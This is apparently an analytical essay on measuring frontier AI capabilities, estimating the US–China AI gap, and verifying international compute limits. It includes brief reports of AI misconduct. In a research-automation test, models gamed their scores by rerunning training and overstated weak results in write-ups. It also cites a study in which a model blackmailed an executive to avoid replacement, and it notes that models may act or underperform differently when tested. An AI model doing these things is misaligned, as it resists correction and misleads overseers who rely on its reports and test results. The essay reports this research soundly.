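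Negotiators could avoid writing a fixed score into an agreement by having a joint body replace each test when it stops being useful. But the two governments would have to agree on a new threshold for each test and trust whoever wrote it. This is one reason limits on training compute are appealing, since compute can be measured in a standard unit.

Trust was already an issue with FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. There is no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, a difference that Epoch AI did not find statistically significant. Even so, it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting a treaty test that a US company had paid for and could partly see.

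GPT-5 Pro's results also show how a single percentage can understate what a model can do. It took the test twice and solved six problems each time, but not the same six, so it solved eight different problems in total. This difference matters much more for a dangerous ability than for a mathematics ranking, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

### AI research: two results that seem to conflict

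Governments have a particular reason to care whether AI can do AI research. If each generation of models helps to build a better one, progress could speed up sharply. The evidence from autumn 2026 seems to conflict.

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

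*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a whole research project, which was to invent a better way of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI allowed for the fact that Sol's method slowed training down and excluded improvements that broke the terms of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

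Both results can be true because they measure different things. OpenAI counted separate tasks that its researchers chose to delegate, and people tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage. Because the mix of tasks changed, that choice may account for part of the rise since March. Performance also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for the systems that run finished models.

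In Epoch AI's test, the model had to find an idea, build it, judge the results and decide what to try next, without anyone dividing up the work or picking out the promising parts. A fairly good success rate on single tasks does not carry over to a chain of them. An agent with a 46% chance at each of ten consecutive tasks would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. The odds are better in real projects because an agent can retry a failed step, but only if it notices the failure. Sol and Fable 5 did poorly at noticing failures. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their scores, and their write-ups presented weak methods as successes, so an evaluator who relied on the write-ups would have recorded two discoveries.

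Differences between the models also explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Epoch AI's main test used models from earlier in 2026, while OpenAI's October figure includes work by newer ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had already been exposed to the human method, scored higher on Epoch AI's task but still fell short of the original.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer and weaker where the work calls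 for judgment, which is consistent with both OpenAI's figure and Epoch AI's.

A treaty clause about models that "can do AI research" would mean little until the parties agreed on which research and how much human help. Better access to AI companies would not necessarily settle what their models can do. METR examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that progress on clearly defined tasks was running at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. But even with far more access than a foreign government would get, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic asked it to withhold had several plausible readings.

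### Models that change, and models that notice

A test measures one version of a model with one set of tools. Developers keep training models after release. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, in September 2026, and a version released five weeks later scored 78.1%, according to ARC Prize's table of results. Users can also make a model more capable by giving it tools. When testers gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code, it wrote a small set of tools for each game in ARC-AGI-3, a later test, including a route-finder for a maze and a program that predicted where the guards would walk. Anyone with enough hardware can also train an open-weight model further, so the people who tested it before release may never see its most capable version.

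Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model did clearly better than chance, though not as well as people. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it seemed to be a test. What a model writes is imperfect evidence of why it acts as it does, but the difference is large.

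That experiment measured how a model chooses to act, not what it is able to do. Tests of ability would have the same problem if a model tried less hard when it recognised that it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Arms inspectors have no ready-made procedure for this, because a warhead does not react to an inspection.

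### What narrow tests can settle

Officials may often only need to know whether a model can do one dangerous thing, such as turn a software flaw into a working attack. A test can show that without placing the model on a common scale of general ability. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is a poor measure of its overall hacking skill, but even its 39% on the rebuilt test would be enough to worry a bank.

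Companies already act on such results. OpenAI put further restrictions on its advanced models in August 2026 after tests of an Astra model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The classified tests that American nuclear laboratories run on Anthropic's models are also narrow, because they cover only help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

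This approach works best when one confirmed success is enough to trigger precautions, whatever the average score. The rule then depends much less on saturation or the choice of scale, and it gives testers a reason to use the strongest set-up they can find. Two governments could adopt it without agreeing on how capable their models are overall.

Tests are much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. A failed attempt shows only that certain testers, with certain tools, did not find the ability in the time they had. Testers cannot ethically try to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as written questions about laboratory work, and must then infer what the answers mean in practice. A rule that let developers release any model that passed would reward half-hearted testing. Regulators would have to define how much effort is enough, for instance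 by setting a minimum number of attempts and requiring the tools that an attacker would have. They would also have to revise those requirements as the tools improved.

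## How far apart are American and Chinese AI, and why do estimates differ?

Both governments want to know who is ahead, and their main evidence is tests with all these faults. Published estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI range from a couple of weeks to a year. Reactions to one model, Kimi K3, covered much of that range in one week.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which produces what users see. Until then, American executives and officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. On July 23, two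 government testing bodies, Britain's UK AISI and the United States' CAISI, published a very different result in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none.

Kimi K3 had caught up at designing web pages but not at breaking into browsers.

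### What the 2.7% means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce scores on a scale modelled on chess ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

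A percentage of such a score means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, each model would win as often as before, but the lead would become 8.4%. The 39-point gap is more informative, because the usual chess formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), converts it into a win rate: voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small lead in voters' preferences, but many everyday questions are too easy to separate two strong models. The Stanford survey also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that companies can improve their Arena rank by privately testing model variants and training on Arena-style data.

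Other tests produce different percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. Bloomberg's own series shows China catching up, but comparing Stanford's 2.7% for March with Bloomberg's 6% for June would suggest that China had fallen back.

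### Lags in months

Measuring the gap in time avoids the problem that capability scales have no natural zero. The usual method is to take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

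The size of the gap depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days on December 3, but by only 64 days, by Raschka's count, when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Neither Kimi nor the American model it had matched changed in between, so the lag grew only because 29 days passed. The leading model also changes often. Since early 2024, the median leader of Epoch AI's index has held the top position for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

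Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States because some strong Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measures open models and puts them four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the gap for China as a whole at three to twelve months. A translation of its report circulates in China as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

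### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight?

The US government's estimates come from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

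CAISI used a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. After rescaling, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

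Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 96% or 97%, equal to or just below GPT-5.5. It scored 32% on CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs between computer languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, whereas an index made up mostly of mathematics would show almost no gap, though this is partly because the mathematics tests are too easy to separate the top models.

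Estimates also depend on whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Part of the difference may come from test questions leaking into training data, and part from developers deliberately tuning models to public tests.

Neither DeepSeek nor CAISI is a neutral judge. Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI's parent agency says part of its mission is to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, reaches nearly the same answer as CAISI. Its index gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, just below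 GPT-5's 150, a lag of eight and a half months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the same model only 2.2 months behind on another well-known index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The eight-month figure looks sound as a measure of broad ability that includes hacking and unfamiliar programming, but the two-month figure may still be right for the work that DeepSeek's tests covered.

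CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six months behind overall, matching an American model from December, and four months behind at hacking, matching one from February. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%, a comparison that Chinese officials cannot check.

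### Turning points into months

Some estimates give only a difference in points. To convert it, divide by the rate at which the best models are improving:

months behind = 12 × (points behind ÷ points gained per year)

On the day of its release, Kimi K3 had 157.3 points on Epoch AI's index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5, a gap of about 5.2. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. That makes Kimi K3 4.4 months behind. Small changes in the inputs move the result a long way:

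| Assumption | Points behind | Points per year | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate since September 2024 | 5.2 | 14 | 4.4 |
| Rate from March 5 to April 23, 2026 | 5.2 | 23.5 | 2.6 |
| Rate from April 23 to June 9, 2026 | 5.2 | 6 | 10.3 |
| Kimi K3 at the top of its error range | 2.8 | 14 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 at the bottom of its error range | 7.7 | 14 | 6.6 |

The rates in the second and third rows are too short-term to trust, because American companies happened to release a big improvement in April and a small one in June. Still, someone who wanted to report a lead of under three months, or of over ten, could calculate either from Epoch AI's unaltered published scores. The last two rows use Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3's score and treat Fable 5's as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

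Looking up dates instead of dividing also requires an arbitrary choice, because a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that an analyst can use the nearest higher-scoring leader, which tends to shorten the lag, or the nearest lower-scoring one, which tends to lengthen it. For Kimi K3, the higher-scoring model is GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 months, and the lower-scoring one is GPT-5.3 Codex, which gives 5.3 months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' scores and measure the distance between them.

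Other indexes use different units and rise at different rates. On the Artificial Analysis scale that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on December 3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The top score had risen by about 45 points in the previous 177 days, or 93 a year, and at that rate the 31-point gap equals four months. Raschka got three months by looking up dates on the same scale. Even Epoch AI's averages don't match its own long-run rate. Its average gaps for open-weight models since January 2026 are eight points and four months, but at the long-run rate eight points would equal nearly seven months.

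### Close in models, far apart in compute

The gap looks much larger when measured by compute. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. This doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, since Chinese companies also have other data centres and rent chips abroad. But a fourteenfold difference between flagship sites is hard to reconcile with models a few months apart, unless compute and ability are only loosely related.

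Models trained with very different amounts of compute can score about the same. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used nearly 90 times as much on Grok 3, which came out a month later. Epoch AI scored R1 at 139.3 and Grok 3 at 138.7.

Part of the explanation is that many Chinese models divide their parameters into specialised groups and use only some of them at a time. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each piece of text, which reduces the computation needed at each step. Followers also save money by skipping experiments that leaders have already shown not to work, and distillation can save more. Above all, training one good model takes only a small part of a large company's compute. Ten thousand H200 chips running at peak speed could supply R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days. Real training is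 perhaps two or three times slower, but a company with a fraction of the compute at the largest American sites could still do it easily.

The rest of the compute goes to research experiments and running models for customers, where efficiency helps but does not remove the difference. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, about three times all the private investment in Chinese AI in 2025, a figure that excludes state money. With more compute, a laboratory can try more ideas and put more copies of a model to work on a problem, but little of this shows up in a model's test score.

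The gap in models could widen again even if it is small today. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese laboratories could fall up to nine months behind under tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. But this is not certain, because the British figures show open models catching up since early 2025.

### What outsiders cannot see

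All these estimates are based on models that people outside the companies could test. American and Chinese companies may both have stronger models that they haven't released, and Raschka notes that a company may have reached a score well before it released anything. The true gap is wider than the public one if American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do, and narrower if Chinese companies hold them back longer.

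Government and military systems are even harder to judge. According to the CNAS report, the best Chinese models could already help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but energy use and slow responses had kept armed forces from using them widely. An outsider can test the public model underneath such a system, but the secret data, special training and way officers use the results may matter more, and neither government is likely to show these to the other.

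Test scores also cannot show how much of Kimi K3's ability Moonshot built and how much it copied through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder thought Kimi K3's weak hacking results fitted the charge. They do fit, since a model trained this way might learn polished coding more easily than long attacks that require trial and error. But a company that had spent less on training for attacks would get similar results. Records of who sent what to Anthropic's servers would be better evidence, but Anthropic holds those, and Moonshot holds Kimi K3's training data.

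Any forecast depends on how heavily Chinese laboratories rely on American models' outputs. If they rely on them heavily, they can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, and losing access would set them back. Losing access would change little if they rely on those outputs only slightly.

Some dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how far behind the leading models it is. Kimi K3 trailed the American models badly in the British and American tests, but in one of ten attempts it still completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. A similar attack could harm a small company with weak security, even if an American model could carry it out more reliably.

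### How each side can use the numbers

American and Chinese officials can support different arguments with existing evidence. American officials who want to show that they are winning can cite CAISI's eight months or Horinger's 7%. Those who want tougher policies can cite Fedasiuk's couple of weeks and argue that the country has no lead to spare. Beijing can cite China Daily's 3% when it asks to be treated as an equal, and the shortage of chips when it argues that Washington is holding China back.

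The choice of estimate changes how much the United States would expect to give up in a deal. Suppose American laboratories stopped improving their best models for six months while Chinese ones continued at the same speed. A three-month lead would be gone after three months, while an eight-month lead would shrink to two. American negotiators who believed the first figure would see the halt as surrendering their country's lead, while those who believed the second might see it as a precaution that required a large sacrifice. It is doubtful that Chinese laboratories would continue at the same speed, however, because those that learn from American models would have less new to learn from.

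A cap on training compute could worry both governments. Suppose they had agreed at the end of 2025 to allow no new training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI had already used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ on Grok 3, while Alibaba had used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ on Qwen3-Max. Beijing could object that Americans would keep models trained on a scale that China would never be allowed to try. Washington could object that the cap would take away America's main advantage, compute, while leaving China's efficiency untouched, since R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute.

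## Could a limit on AI be verified?

Neither government would accept such a cap unless it could check that the other was complying. At present neither could check this with much confidence, even though compute is easier to check than anything else about AI.

### Why proposals count compute

A capability test needs a finished model, and its result depends on who runs it and how. Compute, by contrast, is measured in a fixed unit, comes from physical machines, and has to be planned before training starts. A developer can copy data or a training method in seconds, but 100,000 chips fill a very large building and use as much electricity as a small city.

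A simple rule gives the compute for an ordinary training run:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word. For each token, the model's prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Correcting the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying six by both numbers gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure OpenAI reported. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, as Qwen3 does, only the active ones count.

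A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H200's peak. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it would take more than nine months.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would cap training runs, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would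 have ruled out DeepSeek's R1. It would also be much harder to police than one of 10²⁷, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 1,000 of the chips in the example for 29 days, while a run of 10²⁷ needs a million for the same time.

### How quickly a limit would wear out

Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed halves, 50,000 chips can do in 29 days what used to take 100,000 chips the same time, and the run uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would then permit models it was meant to prevent.

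Nobody knows well how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. One estimate collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that it halved every 8.4 months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that it now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by subjectively weighting the trends at different levels of ability. The median trend is 16× per year.

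These rates matter greatly to an inspector. Satellites can't reliably find sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips. The table takes the run that needs 100,000 chips for 29 days and shows how soon 10,000 chips could match it, also in 29 days.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after one year | Time until 10,000 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 37,000 | 28 months |
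| Ho's best guess | 10× | 10,000 | 12 months |
| MIRI, median trend | 16× | 6,250 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted | 60× | 1,700 | 7 months |

The fastest estimates probably exaggerate the danger from a secret project. They measure how little compute a developer needs to match an existing ability, often using the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the compute. A secret project that tried to surpass every existing model would have no stronger model to learn from.

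Small projects may also gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP by as little as a factor of 20, compared with thousands for large runs. But one of the chips in the example can do 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds, so the estimate is little reassurance about a hidden site with 10,000 of them, which could do much larger runs.

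Even at the slower rates, negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if one consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably stop working. A fixed cap would also hold the leading companies back more each year, since the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold annually, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

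### Compute that the rule of six misses

The rule describes a model learning to predict text, but developers now do much of their work afterwards, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Writing an attempt takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because this step doesn't update the parameters. The total computation therefore depends on how many attempts the model makes, and much of the work looks from outside like answering customers' questions.

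According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stage of training and used a smaller model. Under a limit on total training compute, the newer model would therefore have counted as less worrying.

Developers can also use compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer or try many times when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that works this way, though this hundredfold reduction is illustrative and was not measured. All the existing legal thresholds the paper reviews count training compute but not compute used afterwards.

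*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use long reasoning. This is sensible, but it would cover far more models, including many Chinese ones. Regulators could instead count all the compute a model uses during its life, but they would then need to know what the chips were doing at any given time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

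Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. A limit based on compute alone works badly, and every fix adds to what inspectors have to check.

### Finding the chips

A government would have to find the other country's chips and then determine what they were doing. The simplest first step is for each side to declare its chips and their locations, so the other can compare the list with production and sales records. Existing rules already depend on companies' own reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers give.

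New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that ASML of the Netherlands makes all the most advanced lithography machines and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. But Huawei's newer AI chips come from Chinese factories, and Washington could count those only with Beijing's help or through spies.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were as fast as the chips in the example, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Nobody has shown that such a hidden cluster exists, and intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch AI does. But a government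 could leave one out of its declaration without contradicting any public record.

Satellites can search for hidden sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, the model before the H200, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a container 12 metres long. In one study, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. The sample contained only four small sites, so a determined agency might do better. But none of these figures accounts for deliberate hiding, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site with as many as 100,000 chips.

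Electricity records can help verify a limit because AI data centres tend to draw a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The records also belong to the utilities, and in China the state owns the large grid companies, whose records would be used to check its own promises.

Satellites and electricity records would not reliably reveal a training run spread over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), raises the concern that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. It favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for data centers.

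Inspections could start before any new verification device is ready, because they need permission but no new technology. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moved them. Some proposals add visits to suspicious sites at short notice. These measures would show where the chips were, but not whether they were training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. Inspectors could remove that doubt by having the owner switch the chips off, which is easy to confirm but very expensive for the owner.

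### Finding out what the chips are doing

The main proposal for checking chips that stay on goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit suggested that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights while the developer keeps the training data and settings. A verifier would then repeat short stretches of the training run to check whether one snapshot led to the next.

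Later researchers extended the idea to everything a data centre does. The owner would account for its chips' working hours and show that too few were left unexplained for a forbidden run. The unexplained share would have to be small. The 100,000 chips in the example do nearly 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so 8% of their hours would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a million chips, 0.8% would be enough.

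Repeating the work also requires a computer that both governments trust with a company's code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, lists further unsolved problems, including how to detect false records designed to pass a check that repeats only part of the work.

Sensors could check the records without anyone opening the chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program learned the current patterns of idling and answering requests, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

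This is the most encouraging experiment so far, because the program had not been given any examples of forbidden training. Earlier programs that had learned from such examples generally did well, but one caught only 43% of forbidden training disguised in a way its examples hadn't covered. However, Kimpson used a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3 and did not test reinforcement learning. The sensor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would set off about 270,000 false alarms a day.

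A more serious weakness is that the monitoring program needs an accurate recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts the recording, the program can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Testing the program with known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

Other devices would monitor the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. Scher and Thiergart favour physically restricting the connections between chips. Chips in groups of, say, 128 would communicate freely with each other, but their connection to the outside would be fast enough only for sending text to customers, not for the constant exchange of corrections that large training runs need. Most of the parts already exist, and inspectors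 would not have to see any code. The restriction would suit chips that serve customers, but it cannot cover a whole industry because it would severely hamper lawful training.

Chips themselves could also help verify a limit. Some already offer *confidential computing*, which can prove what code a chip is running without revealing the data. Future chips could reveal their rough location by how long they take to respond to distant servers, or stop working unless their licence is renewed. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined government, and replacing them with new ones would take years.

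Trust in the manufacturer is a harder problem. Inspectors cannot fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Washington would have to rely on Huawei's chips to report on their owners, and Beijing would have to rely on Nvidia's. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. A mechanism that reports to a foreign government is close to what the regulator said it feared.

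Whistleblowers could expose things that monitoring equipment misses, such as a secret data centre, a false record or a tampered sensor. RAND's Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An American or Chinese engineer who told the rival government about a secret military project would also risk prison. Interviews with staff have the same weakness, and silence from whistleblowers or interviewees would prove very little.

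### How soon could the checks work?

Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. Their report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Verification for International AI Governance*, classifies rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but probably verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the devices in and beside chips until research makes substantial progress.

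The disagreement is largely about access. Scher and Thiergart assume governments badly want an agreement. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the rules will cover armed forces and intelligence agencies, which will insist on secrecy. The second assumption is closer to the position of the United States and China in 2026, so the slower estimate seems the better guide.

Both governments could begin research on verification before deciding whether they want a limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

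### What an inspection gives away

A state may demand secrecy in good faith. States seldom limit their weapons, even when doing so would save both sides money, and the usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help in a war.

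Their model has one state that might build weapons and another that watches it. Let τ be the chance that the watching state detects a violation. It must be high enough to make cheating unattractive, a minimum that can be written τ_min. But the inspections that raise τ also expose military secrets. Above some level, τ_max, the watching state has learned so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if:

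τ_min ≤ τ_max

Inspections that revealed only compliance would carry no such danger, and in the model they would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find the opposite in Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction then looked like evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

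Inspecting a data centre could expose much that its owner wants to hide. An inspector might learn how the company connects its chips, which customers it serves and where a thief could get at the model weights. A map of every large site could help an air force choose targets. Even a power meter could reveal a sudden rise in activity at an intelligence agency's data centre during a crisis. As training methods improve, inspectors have to look for smaller violations, and they need more access to have the same chance of finding them. The gap between the least access one side needs and the most the other can safely give is therefore likely to shrink, leaving less room for an agreement.

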